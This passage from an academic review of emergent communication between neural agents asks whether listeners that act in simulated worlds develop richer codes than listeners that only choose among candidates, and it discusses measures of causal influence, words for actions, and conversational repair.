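The complaint about elementary inputs is weaker, since nearly half of the surveyed studies used images or other raw input at least sometimes. Hazra, Dixit and Sen gave their own listener a list of attribute values for each square of a small grid.

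### From one choice to a sequence of actions

Suppose the listener stands at the left end of a row of squares, and the speaker wants it to push the blue square, which is two steps to the right. The listener has to step right twice and then push. The message stays the same throughout, but the correct action depends on where the listener is.

Hazra and colleagues describe this kind of task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of situations in which each action affects what happens next. The table compares the task with a referential game, using m for the message, wₜ for the state of the world at step t, and aₜ for the listener's action.

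| | Choosing listener | Acting listener |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | m and the candidates | m and the current state wₜ |
| What it decides | One choice | An action aₜ at every step |
| What the decision changes | Only the score | The next state, wₜ₊₁ = T(wₜ, aₜ) |
| What it tries to maximise | The reward for that choice | Σ γᵗ rₜ, the sum of rewards over all steps |

The function T gives the rules of the world, such as where a block ends up after a push. The number γ is at most 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 0.95, a reward ten steps later counts for about 60% of its full value. A referential game is the special case with only one step, so T has no effect.

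An untrained listener is much less likely to succeed by luck when it has to act. With four candidates, it picks the correct one a quarter of the time. If it has six possible actions at each step, as in the game by Bogin and colleagues, the chance that its first three actions are "right, right, push" is 1 in 216. For a particular sequence of eight actions, the chance is about 1 in 1.7 million. The odds are better if several routes work, but they fall quickly as tasks get longer.

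Agents trained by reward learn mostly from their successes. In a referential game, lucky guesses give both agents something to learn from in the first few rounds. A listener that has to act in a world may go through thousands of rounds without a reward, and a failure doesn't show whether the speaker sent a poor message, the listener misunderstood a good one, or the listener understood it and then got lost. Bogin and colleagues found that the usual reinforcement learning methods failed in their world, even though the listener got small extra rewards for collecting objects along the way.

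However, a trained listener can do fairly well even when the messages carry no information. When Hazra and Dixit sent random messages to a listener that had to walk to one of five objects, it still succeeded 40% of the time after training, probably because it could visit several objects before its time ran out. A single guess among five candidates would succeed only 20% of the time. When the listener had to push or pull one of three objects, it succeeded 19% of the time, close to the roughly 17% expected from guessing both the object and the action. Success rates in acting games therefore need to be compared with those for uninformative messages, as they do in referential games.

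### Words a choosing listener can do without

The listener in a referential game only picks an object, so the agents have no use for verbs. If the listener might have to walk to the object, push it or pull it, the speaker would also have to convey which action to take. This takes about 1.58 more bits (log₂ 3) if the three actions are equally common. In the four-object world, the agents would need to distinguish 12 instructions instead of 4 objects.

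Other kinds of expression become useful for similar reasons:

- *Repetition.* "Push it twice" leaves the square in a different place from "push it once".
- *Order.* "Move the circle, then the square" differs from the reverse if the circle is in the square's way.
- *Manner.* "Push it gently" is worth saying only in a world where a hard push could break something.

None of this affects a listener that picks from a set of candidates, because its reward depends only on which one it picks. Bailey and colleagues describe a related theoretical result by Steinert-Threlkeld, that in a referential game with fixed-length messages and a finite number of states, the best code can be at most trivially compositional, as "blue circle" is. "Twice", by contrast, modifies the action that another word names.

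But the listener may not have to act for agents to develop words for actions. The speaker in Hazra, Dixit and Sen's game receives its instruction already divided into a verb, some adjectives and a noun, so "push" is just another input value, like "blue" or "square". An experimenter could create a need for verbs in a referential game by using short films as candidates, so that the listener had to tell a film of someone pushing a square from one of someone pulling it.

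Even "twice" is partly a description in their experiment. A heavy object moves only after two pulls, and the listener cannot see which objects are heavy. The speaker can therefore report the object's weight, and the listener can learn that heavy objects need a second pull.

More importantly, consequences can determine which distinctions are worth communicating. For example, a square's weight matters if the listener has to move it, but not if the listener only has to point at it. In a referential game, the distractors determine which distinctions are useful, and these won't necessarily be the ones that would be useful in a practical task.

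### Is meaning a mapping?

Zubek and colleagues have a more basic objection. They argue that making the agents' world more complex will not be enough while researchers keep certain assumptions about communication, such as that symbols already exist. Researchers give the agents a set of discrete symbols and a separate channel for sending them, so the models cannot explain how a movement or a sound becomes a symbol.

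Another assumption is that communication mainly describes things, but people also use signals to influence each other directly. Zubek and colleagues mention the gestures for "come closer" and "stay away", which work without describing anything.

They also reject what they call the mapping metaphor, the idea that a signal's meaning is the thing it stands for. In most models, an observer could write down the whole code as a table of signals and objects, and neither the agents' actions nor their history together would add anything to it. The criticism applies to the measures as well as the games, since topographic similarity compares the signals with the objects in that table.

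They propose instead to treat language as a way of controlling an interaction. A simulation by Grouchy and others illustrates this idea. Robots that could not see each other had to meet to reproduce, and they could hear each other's continuous signals. In some populations, each robot's signal came to depend on the one it was hearing, and the exchange guided the two robots towards each other. A table matching signals to objects would not show how this works.

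By this standard, letting the listener act solves only part of the problem. In Hazra, Dixit and Sen's setup, the speaker still uses ready-made symbols, sends them once at the start and encodes a fixed instruction. An observer could write that code down as a table too, with instructions in place of objects.

The argument is convincing about what most models leave out, but it is less clear that description is the wrong place to start. In most of Grouchy's populations, the signals corresponded to the robot's position along one axis, which is close to a description, and the more complex exchanges developed from these simpler signals. Zubek and colleagues also discuss robots that first learned names for places and then used them to arrange meetings.

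The best evidence cited for the benefits of acting comes from Hill and others, whose agent followed instructions in human language. The agent handled new combinations better when it saw a three-dimensional world from its own viewpoint and could look around. This suggests that acting can help an agent learn systematically, but this agent did not have to invent a code.

Zubek and colleagues accept that researchers can reasonably study one source of complexity at a time if they do so deliberately, but warn that the sources may be hard to separate. A researcher who uses a referential game to test whether networks can combine colour and shape has a good reason to leave out the other sources, but would need more than a referential game to explain how words get their meanings.

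### Reasons to keep the listener still

Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou (2022), in *Emergent Language-Based Coordination In Deep Multi-Agent Systems*, defend studying reference as a first step. They call the ability to denote specific items "the building block for more complex forms of collaboration", including the use and manipulation of objects. The acting games partly support this. In Hazra, Dixit and Sen's game, a listener cannot push the blue square until it knows which object the speaker means, so the game contains a referential game. This does not settle whether agents should learn to refer before they learn to act, and Grouchy's robots show that agents can coordinate without referring to any outside object.

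Movement also makes a code harder to study, which is a practical reason to leave it out. In a referential game, agents need a code to do better than chance. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that in more complex environments, where messages are only one of several aids, researchers first have to show that the agents use them at all. A drop in performance when they remove the channel isn't enough evidence, because the extra network connections may have helped the agents learn even if they never communicated.

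The opposite mistake is also possible, because agents can fail at a task despite having a good code. Hazra and colleagues found that in most rounds where the listener had not completed its task, its network gave the most weight to the correct square of the grid, so it had apparently identified the target. In one example, the listener kept stepping forwards and backwards without reaching the target. This round would have counted as a success in a referential game, and that score would have been a more accurate measure of whether the agents shared a code.

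### A code that transferred to a task with several moves

If reference is a building block, a code from a referential game should be useful to a listener that acts. *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication* (AAAI 2024) tests this directly. Each picture shows two shapes, with one to the right of, above, or diagonally above the other. Five kinds of shape and four spatial relations give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations, of which the researchers held out 20.

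The agents first played a referential game with messages of six symbols from a set of five. The speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same arrangement. On held-out combinations, the listener found the target among 20 candidates close to 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

The researchers then stopped training the speaker and gave its messages to a new listener, which had to learn to identify the 20 held-out combinations from the messages alone. It was right 90.8% of the time. New listeners were right only about 32% of the time when the speakers came from games in which both players had seen identical pictures.

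The final task required action:

1. The speaker sees a picture of a goal, such as a square above a circle, and sends its usual message.
2. A new listener sees the two objects on a grid of three by three squares, but not the picture of the goal.
3. At each step, the listener chooses a square and a direction. If there is an object in that square, it moves one square in that direction.
4. The listener receives a reward of 1 when the arrangement is right and loses 0.01 for each other step. It has at most 20 steps.

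The listener learned the task almost as quickly as one given the correct spatial relation directly. Listeners given the goal picture as features from a pretrained image network reached the same level more slowly, and a listener given the raw pixels failed to learn the task. The paper gives these results only as learning curves, so the differences are hard to quantify.

The researchers also trained a speaker and listener from scratch on the moving task, and this pair did worse than the one with the transferred code. They suggest that a referential game is a better place to start because it gives the speaker more effective feedback. The comparison isn't quite even, since the transferred speaker had already trained for a long time. But the result fits the concern that rewards in acting games are too rare and too ambiguous for a code to develop easily.

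The transfer shows that a code for describing things can also guide a listener who changes them, as Lewis's lanterns did. The listener could treat every description as an instruction because its only job was to make the grid match the description. If it sometimes had to break up an arrangement instead, "square above circle" would not be enough, and the speaker would need something like a verb to indicate which action to take.

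The test was also easier than it might have been, because the goals came from combinations the speaker had seen in training and the new listener learned to interpret the messages while practising the task. The researchers call the task "somewhat simple" and leave it to future work to connect messages to actions.

### How much of the objection survives

Most research on compositional codes does use a listener that doesn't act. But the claim that its inputs are elementary was already too broad when Hazra and Dixit applied it to Havrylov and Titov's photographs, and it also applies to Hazra and Dixit's own grid world.

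The effect of a stationary listener on the code is less clear. Neither of the two papers that raised the objection compared its acting listener with one that only chose among the same objects, so their results cannot separate the effect of acting from the effect of having more to communicate. The 2024 experiment comes closer to such a comparison, and its result favours starting with a referential game.

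The objection is strongest against broad conclusions from these games. A high score in a referential game is no evidence that a code could convey an order of actions or a number of repetitions, or that the agents could adjust to each other as the situation changes. That limit is acceptable when studying whether networks can recombine colours and shapes, but it is serious when explaining how language arose among people who were doing things together, or when building agents that must cooperate on practical tasks.

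## Games in which the listener moves and alters objects

A listener that can move may finish its task without help from messages. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, put a listener in a small walled room with an object to find. The listener sees only the square it occupies and the one in front of it, while the speaker sees the whole room. Even without messages, the listener can learn to succeed in every round by searching until it finds the object. Unger and Bruni therefore counted how many steps the listener needed. Messages shortened the search considerably when the speaker could send one at every step, and by less when it had to wait longer between messages.

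One way to check that the messages matter is to compare results with and without them, as Unger and Bruni did. A more direct way is to test whether the messages change what the listener does.

### Checking that the listener listens

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means the messages change what the other agent does. Most measures in use at the time, including context independence, tested only for signalling.

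To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. The program puts the listener in a particular situation, gives it each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. The measure is the average, over many situations o, of

Σ p(m) p(a | m, o) log₂ [p(a | m, o) / p(a | o)],

where m is the message, a is the listener's next action, and p(a | o) is the probability of that action averaged over all messages.

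Suppose the blue square is on the listener's left and the red circle is on its right. The speaker sends *b* for the square and *a* for the circle, each half the time. If the listener goes left 90% of the time after *b* and 10% of the time after *a*, the causal influence is about 0.53 bits. If it goes left half the time regardless of the message, the influence is zero.

The program has to do this calculation separately for each situation. If the square is on the left in half of the rounds and on the right in the other half, *b* will precede a step to the left as often as a step to the right. A measure that pools all the rounds would then show no connection between message and action, even though the listener is following the messages. Lowe and colleagues found this flaw in the one existing measure designed to detect listening.

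They also showed that evidence of signalling can be misleading. In their experiment, two agents each choose an action, and the combination determines each agent's payoff. The payoffs change every round, and the agents' interests only partly coincide. Both agents see all the payoffs, and each can send a symbol before acting.

After training, the agents seemed to announce what they were about to do. The table shows the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, where zero means no connection, for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

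| Version of the game | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace every message before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| A separate network produces the messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, no message ever arrived, so the agents could not have been informing each other. Yet their messages predicted their actions about as well as in the normal game. Measurements of causal influence confirmed that messages in the normal game had almost no effect. Changing the message made practically no difference to the other agent's behaviour in 89% of test games with two actions and in 99.9% with eight.

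The apparent signals were a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used the same layers of its network to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so any output connected to them tended to vary with the action, even if the researchers never trained the message output. The link between messages and actions almost disappeared when a separate network produced the messages. The agents also had little reason to listen, since they could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoffs alone as with the messages.

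Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring causal influence and checking whether agents earn more reward when trained with a channel than without one. Switching off the channel after training is a poor substitute for that comparison, because a network may fail only because its input has become unfamiliar. Their measure of causal influence covers only the listener's next action. In a longer task, a message may have effects many steps later, and tracing them takes much more computation.

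### Words for actions and agents

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) has the clearest examples of words for actions. Its agents move around an open plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal made up of an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should act. The blue agent's goal might be for the red agent to go to the green landmark, and the red agent can learn this only from the blue one.

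All the agents see the landmarks, but each from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, so words like "left" or "top" would be useless. In the main experiments the agents cannot see each other. Each agent can send one symbol per step from a set of up to 20.

Without communication, the best the agents could do was head for the middle of the landmarks. Their average penalty in tests was 0.92, compared with 0.39 when they could communicate. This is good evidence of listening, because the agents had no other way to learn what another agent's goal required them to do.

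Two agents developed a separate symbol for each type of action and each landmark colour. Mordatch and Abbeel labelled these symbols "GOTO", "GREEN" and so on, to make the exchanges readable. Larger groups also developed symbols for the agents themselves, and used different symbols for the red agent and a red landmark. The agents developed no symbol for anything obvious from the context, such as the landmark or type of action when there was only one.

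In the two-agent game, the symbol for the action came first, which Mordatch and Abbeel attribute to the time that movement takes. An agent that receives "GOTO" can start moving towards the middle of the landmarks and adjust its course when the colour arrives. A listener that makes a single choice after reading the whole message would gain nothing from receiving the action symbol first. This order was not a general rule of grammar, since the code for three agents had no fixed word order.

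The listeners also responded sensibly to some situations absent from training. When two landmarks had the colour the speaker named, the listener went midway between them. When two agents directed a third to different places, it went somewhere in between. These responses suggest that the symbols had a stable effect on movement, although a person would probably ask which landmark the speaker meant.

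Mordatch and Abbeel then took away the symbols and let the agents see each other. An agent that wanted another to go to a landmark looked towards it, and the other agent followed its gaze. When the agents could see each other's positions but not where each was looking, the first agent walked to the landmark to guide the second. If the second agent could neither see nor receive symbols, the first pushed it there. The agents turned looking and walking into signals, whereas in an ordinary referential game they can communicate only by the means the experimenter provides.

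The code did not come from the task alone, however. The agents earned an extra reward for correctly predicting each other's goals, which encouraged clear messages. They also paid a price for rare symbols. The program calculated the probability of symbol k as

p(k) = nₖ / (α + n − 1),

where nₖ is how often the agents had used that symbol, n is the total number of symbols used, and α is a constant. It then rewarded the agents with the logarithm of this probability. Ignoring α, a symbol that made up half of all previous use would cost about 0.7, and one that made up a hundredth would cost about 4.6. Mordatch and Abbeel had first tried allowing fewer symbols, but the agents got stuck with codes that confused different concepts. The penalty let them experiment with many symbols early on and settle on a few later.

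As Bogin and colleagues point out, the training method also relied on knowing the exact rules of the world, which the program used to calculate how a small change in an action would affect the result. This advantage is rare outside simulations. Each speaker also received its goal already divided into an action, a place and an agent, so the experiment shows that agents can find symbols for these parts, but not that they would discover the parts themselves.

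### Colours, counts and missions

Bogin and colleagues' agents had to learn from pixels, in a five-by-five grid with blocks of different colours. The speaker sees the starting position and a picture of the goal, such as two yellow blocks, and sends one message before the listener moves. The listener's mission is to collect certain blocks, to collect and paint them, or to collect them and bring them to the top row. It fails if it walks over a block of the wrong kind.

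Standard reinforcement learning struggled partly because untrained speakers send different messages for the same goal, so the listener has nothing stable to learn from. Bogin and colleagues therefore adapted the obverter technique, in which a speaker chooses the message that it would understand best. Their speaker converts the goal into one vector and each possible message into another, and builds up the message whose vector is closest to the goal's. Training moves the two vectors closer together after a success and farther apart after a failure. Since the speaker no longer picks symbols at random, it tends to send the same message for similar goals from the start.

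The table shows how often the listener completed its task. In the fixed-code condition, the experimenters gave every task its own random sequence of symbols, so only the listener had to learn. The last column gives the better of two versions of the new method, in which the agents ignore the order of the symbols.

| Colours | Counts | Missions | Possible tasks | Standard reinforcement learning | Fixed arbitrary code | Consistent speaker |
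|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 13% | 35% | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 5% | 22% | 93% |

The standard method reached 91% on a referential game with coloured shapes but only 5% on a game with three missions. A method that works when the listener only has to choose may therefore be of little use when the listener has to act.

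In the fixed-code column, the listener mastered 24 arbitrary messages when it only had to collect blocks, but failed most of the 18 tasks when it sometimes had to paint them as well. The number of messages therefore can't be the main reason for its failure. A holistic code seems much harder to learn when the messages also determine which kind of action to take. Bogin and colleagues note that a larger network with more training could probably memorise the arbitrary code, so the difference is in how quickly listeners learn.

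One of the codes that emerged for collecting blocks was mostly compositional:

| | Yellow | Red | Maroon | Grey | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 7 6 | 2 6 | 4 6 | 5 6 | 8 6 |
| Two blocks | 7 0 | 2 0 | 4 0 | 5 0 | 8 |
| Three blocks | 7 3 | 2 3 | 4 3 | 1 | 9 |

Twelve of the fifteen messages combine a symbol for the colour with a symbol for the count. Unlike colour or shape, a count describes a group of blocks rather than any one of them. But agents can develop symbols for counts without a listener that acts. The agents in the earlier study of iterated learning and numeric concepts also developed compositional codes for quantities, and they only had to describe what they saw.

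Bogin and colleagues expected several missions to make the symbols for colours and counts more independent of context, since the agents would need "yellow" and "two" for collecting, painting and bringing alike. But with three colours and three counts, the average context independence of colours and counts fell from 0.29 with one mission to 0.25 with three in the version that ignored symbol order, and from 0.42 to 0.20 in the other. The decline may be noise, since each setting had only three runs, but there is no sign that more varied action led to more structure.

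### Describing something to build

In *Learning to Communicate and Solve Visual Blocks-World Tasks* (Zhang, Lewis and colleagues, 2019), the listener builds stacks of blocks to match a picture that only the speaker sees. The picture shows stacks of small, medium and large square blocks on a ten-by-ten grid, and the speaker describes it in 15 symbols from a set of ten. At each step, the listener sees only what it has built so far, and it either drops a block of one of the three sizes into one of ten columns or declares the work finished. The round ends if the listener drops a block that doesn't belong in the picture.

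The agents trained on structures of up to 15 or 25 blocks, excluding sizes that were multiples of five. They could usually complete new structures within this range, including those of the omitted sizes. With larger structures they made some progress but did less well than a single agent that could see both the target and the work so far. In every run, the first wrong block still left a structure that followed the stacking rules at least 80% of the time, compared with 20% for blocks dropped at random.

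The training method affected what the messages had to convey. Supervised training made the listener copy one correct sequence, from left to right and from the bottom up, and the listener was nearly always certain which block came next. A listener rewarded for every correct block spread its probability over several correct placements, so the message specified what to build but not the order of the steps.

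A third group received rewards only at the end of the round. These agents performed somewhat worse, but they reused certain sequences of two to five symbols more often than the supervised agents did. To test whether the sequences meant anything, Zhang and colleagues sent the listeners invented messages and counted how many blocks they placed before breaking the stacking rules. The figures below are for agents trained on up to 25 blocks.

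| Training | Random symbols | One common sequence, then random symbols | Common sequences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Reward for each block | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Reward at the end | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

The listeners trained with delayed rewards could do little with random symbols but built sensible structures from new combinations of common sequences, so parts of the messages evidently had some meaning for them. Of all the listeners, they also coped best with messages missing the first symbol or two. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty of learning from delayed rewards may have forced the agents to develop a more robust code. They did not establish what any sequence meant (for example, "tall tower" or "large block on the left") or whether it meant the same thing in every position.

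### What things are for

In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), the right answer depends on what objects can be used for, although nothing moves. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They take turns sending single symbols from a set of ten until one of them chooses a tool, and both win if it is the better one for that fruit. For a peach, a spoon is better than an axe, and an axe is better than a hammer.

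The program works this out from lists of features. A blade makes a tool good for cutting, and a crunchy fruit counts as hard. Some features, such as having a handle, never affect the result. In a referential game with the same objects, the speaker might well rely on handles if they helped distinguish the candidates.

Some tools are useful for most fruits, so agents could do quite well without communicating. They scored 84.8% without messages and 96.9% with them. When they could also remember earlier turns, they scored 88.5% without messages and 97.4% with them. Agents with memory but no messages had found another way to communicate. For example, the agent with the tools would pass its turn if the first tool had a round end, and the other agent used the pass as information.

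Bouchacourt and Baroni then used a refined version of causal influence to check that the agents were listening. In 88% of the games between agents without memory, each agent sent at least one message that clearly affected the other's next move, compared with 1.4% when the program blocked the messages. Agents with memory influenced each other in 78% of games. In Kottur and colleagues' game of questions, a sensible code emerged only after the researchers erased one agent's memory, but the tools game did not need this.

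The messages carried information about both the fruit and the tools. A classifier given the whole exchange identified the fruit 37% of the time, against about 6% for guessing from how common each fruit was. It identified the two tools 31% and 24% of the time, against 8% to 9% for guessing. The agents chose the right tool far more often than the classifier identified the right fruit. The symbols may have grouped fruits by what had to be done to them, such as cutting, but the classifiers only identified objects, so they did not test this.

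The two agents also kept separate codes, although each played both roles. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made an agent play with a copy of itself, success fell to 67%, lower than with no messages. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents, which also played both roles, did develop a shared code, but they played in a community of ten.

### Push, pull and heavy

Hazra and Dixit designed gComm to give the listener more to do than pick out an object. Each round starts with an instruction such as "push a red circle". The speaker receives it as a list of 18 yes-or-no entries that encode the task and the object's size, shape, colour and weight. The speaker then sends a few symbols to the listener, only at the start of the round. The listener sees a four-by-four grid but not the instruction, and must walk to the right object before pushing or pulling it. Each distractor shares the target's colour, shape or both.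 The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

The software includes several artificial speakers for comparison. One always sends the same message, so the listener has to act without help. Another, the "perfect speaker", passes on the instruction unchanged. The table shows average rewards, which here equal success rates, over 100 test rounds of up to ten steps each.

| Speaker | Walk to one of five objects | Push or pull one of three objects |
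|---|---|---|
| Constant message | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Learned messages | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Perfect speaker | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The learned messages clearly helped, achieving 52% of the improvement that the perfect speaker produced for walking and 57% for pushing and pulling. They probably also conveyed the action at least some of the time. A listener that always knew the target but had to guess between pushing and pulling would succeed in at most half of the rounds, and in about 43% if it handled the grid no better than the perfect speaker's listener did. But with 100 test rounds, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

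All objects were light in these runs. Hazra and colleagues included hidden weight in their experiments and also tried to improve the code with two "intrinsic" rewards, which the agents earn for how they communicate rather than for completing the task.

1. The first reward is for informative messages. A separate network reads the symbols and tries to reconstruct the instruction. The agents earn more when it gives a higher probability to the right words.
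2. The second reward is for influence. At each step, the program compares the listener's action probabilities after the real message with their average over other possible messages. The agents earn more when the difference is larger.

The second reward is essentially Lowe and colleagues' measure of causal influence, used to train the agents instead of to test them. A high influence score after such training is weaker evidence of useful communication, because the agents were rewarded for influence itself. Success at the task is still an independent check.

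On the walking task, agents trained with both task and intrinsic rewards did as well as those with the perfect speaker, and their topographic similarity was about 0.9. When Hazra and colleagues trained agents on the intrinsic rewards alone, the listener performed much worse, but topographic similarity still reached about 0.6. A good part of the structure therefore came from requiring that another network be able to recover the instruction from the message, which is close to a reconstruction game. That part is not evidence that acting on the world makes a code compositional.

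Hazra and colleagues then tested instructions that the agents had not seen in training. For the first three tests in the table, the red square had appeared in training only as a distractor. For the last one, the agents had practised "push", "push twice" and "pull" but not "pull twice".

| New instruction | Without intrinsic rewards | With intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a red square | 73% | 80% |
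| Push a red square | 67% | 72% |
| Pull a red square | 67% | 73% |
| Pull a red square twice | 65% | 70% |

The results for the red square fit the speaker's code. In a sample of the messages, one symbol gave the shape and another the colour, and the message for the red square combined the two correctly. But the speaker used the same message for blue and yellow circles, and swapped the colour symbols for blue and yellow cylinders. Across runs, topographic similarity correlated at 0.75 with success on the red square.

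"Pull twice" is the most interesting test, because success would mean that the agents had learned "twice" as a separate idea and applied it to a new verb. "Twice" applies to heavy objects, which need two pulls, but the listener can't see an object's weight. The program sets the weight at random in each round, so Hazra and colleagues conclude that the listener must rely on the speaker to know when a second pull is necessary.

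This conclusion doesn't follow from the game as described. The listener chooses each action from the current grid and the message, with no memory of earlier steps. If it pulls a heavy square and nothing moves, the grid looks the same, so the listener will give each action the same probability as before and will most likely pull again. If the round ends once the object has moved, a listener that had learned only "pull" could therefore pass the test without a symbol for "heavy". This explanation is more plausible because separate parts of the network handle pushing and pulling, and the part for pulling had never been trained on an instruction with "twice".

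It would have been useful to compare this result with one where the symbol for weight was held constant and the other symbols were left intact. If the listener had still succeeded about 65% to 70% of the time, the symbol for weight would have been unnecessary. The sample of the code includes only symbols for shape and colour, so it doesn't settle the matter either. The result is only weak evidence for a reusable word for "twice".

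### Help from the experimenters

Most of these agents needed more than a reward for completing the task. Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded them for predicting goals, Bogin and colleagues taught each agent to do the tasks alone before it had to communicate, and Hazra and colleagues rewarded informative messages. Unger and Bruni aimed to show that standard reinforcement learning is enough if the environment gives agents a reason to communicate. But even their speaker received detailed feedback, because its reward was the listener's estimate of its own future performance.

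More recent work goes further by specifying what the agents should talk about. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) compares a code that two agents develop from scratch with a system in which each agent learns to predict how its world will change, plans its next moves and sends the plan to the other. The second system was more effective at complex coordination and needed less training, and the paper concludes that a single reward for the task is not enough to produce a reliable code. That conclusion is reasonable for engineers, but the system is less useful for studying which meanings agents will invent, because the designer has already decided that messages should contain plans.

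### New meanings in small worlds

The acting games did produce meanings that the usual referential game has no use for, but the worlds remained simple.

| Game | Where it takes place | How objects differ | New kinds of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordatch and Abbeel | Open plane with a few landmarks | Colour | Actions and agents, each with its own symbol |
| Bogin and colleagues | 5 × 5 grid | Colour | Counts, with their own symbols, and missions |
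| Zhang and colleagues | 10 × 10 grid | Size and position | Arrangements of many blocks |
| Bouchacourt and Baroni | No space to move in | 11 features of fruits, 15 of tools | Possibly what a fruit requires |
| Hazra and colleagues | 4 × 4 grid | Shape, colour, size and weight | Probably push and pull, possibly heavy |

Three of the five games still depend on colour to identify things, and only the tools game uses objects with anything like the variety of real ones. Bogin and colleagues even used colour to convey part of each mission to the speaker. A pink mark in the picture of the goal meant "paint" and a black one meant "bring".

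The evidence that agents develop words for actions is strongest when the experimenters give the speaker the action as a separate part of its goal. Mordatch and Abbeel did this, and each action got a symbol. In the two games where the speaker had to work out its goal from a picture, the listeners handled the blocks correctly, but the researchers did not identify a symbol that meant "paint" or a sequence that meant "put a large block here".

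## Two-way talk, conflicting interests and meanings beyond one object

In *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, a review of the field, Brandizzi (2023) notes that even games with actions other than talking typically rely on a single signal rather than a dialogue. In most games, both players also want the same outcome, and a message is about one thing the speaker can see. Researchers have lifted each of these restrictions, with different effects on the code.

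### Letting the listener answer

Someone who has never seen a tiger, but has read that it is a big cat with stripes, can recognise one in a picture. *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017) builds a game on this idea. The speaker sees a photograph of a mammal, while the listener has only a short written description of each candidate. After each message from the speaker, the listener either replies or ends the round by picking a description, with a limit of ten exchanges. Because only the speaker sees an image, the players can't win by comparing pixel values.

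The listener picked the right description for 86% of new photographs of the 60 mammals used in training. Conversations were longer for harder animals. Evtimova and colleagues measured difficulty by how well a separate image classifier recognised each animal, and this score had a correlation of −0.81 with average conversation length.

As a conversation went on, the listener's messages became more predictable and the speaker's less so. Evtimova and colleagues suggest that the listener was asking more and more specific questions, which were harder to answer. They did not decode the messages, so this is a conjecture. But the listener's replies must have affected the speaker, because it had no memory and the photograph stayed the same, so nothing else could have changed what it was likely to send.

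The experiment provides little evidence about structure, because each message was a list of up to 32 zeros and ones sent all at once, which the researchers acknowledge rules out syntax. Longer lists did improve performance on ten mammals the agents had never encountered. With 32 entries, the listener ranked the right description among its top seven choices out of 70 up to 45% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

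### Repair over a noisy channel

People also reply to show they missed something, as in "Huh?" or "The blue one?" Linguists call this repair. Nikolaus (2024), in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, tested whether agents would develop repair if part of each message got lost.

In the main experiment, objects had four attributes with four values each, and the listener chose between two candidates. The speaker sent ten symbols, each a 0 or a 1. With a fixed probability, the program replaced a symbol with a mark showing the listener that a symbol was missing. In one version of the game, the listener could send back a 0 or a 1 after every symbol.

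Without noise, agents identified nearly all new objects whether or not the listener could reply. With noise, agents whose listener could reply did better at every noise level, and their advantage was largest when the channel lost 70% of the symbols. At that level, they did better with ten symbols than agents without replies did with twenty. When Nikolaus switched the noise off for the test, the two groups did about equally well. Replies therefore helped agents get a message through the noise but didn't make them better at describing new objects.

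The replies were not requests for clarification, either, since they were unrelated to whether the last symbol had been lost. Many repeated the speaker's last symbol, and some depended on the attributes of the two candidates, although the speaker could see only the target. When Nikolaus trained the listener to report only lost symbols, the agents did better than agents without replies but worse than agents that had developed their own use for replies.

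A simplified example shows why information about the candidates is useful. The target is a blue circle and the distractor is a blue square. Without replies, the speaker doesn't know which attribute matters, so it might use five symbols for colour and five for shape. If the channel loses 70% of symbols, the chance that at least one shape symbol arrives is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the listener's first reply conveys that the candidates differ in shape, the speaker can use the remaining nine symbols for shape, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%.

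The example also suggests why topographic similarity was substantially lower with replies. The speaker would describe the same blue circle by its shape in this round and by its colour when the distractor is a red circle. Topographic similarity compares objects with messages and ignores the rest of the exchange, so this variation would lower the score. Nikolaus likewise suggests that the messages became more dependent on context. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the agents communicated less systematically.

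Agents can also cope with noise without replies from the listener. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained agents on photographs, using a channel that lost symbols at random. The speaker's only feedback was whether the round had succeeded. It developed redundant messages, so the listener could often identify the target from the symbols that arrived. Vital and colleagues object that Nikolaus's listener interrupts after every symbol, which is unlike taking turns in a conversation.

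In a third kind of repair, agents check their own messages. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave each of two agents a private state that the other needed to know, and sent each agent an echo of its own message. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the symbol they had chosen, but this self-checking depended on the echo that the experimenters supplied. Wu and Xiao are interested in how messages about oneself arise, and they leave open whether such agents experience anything.

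Letting the listener answer changed the code, because a message's meaning could now depend on the messages around it. This had also happened in Kottur and colleagues' question-and-answer game.

### Bargaining with hidden values

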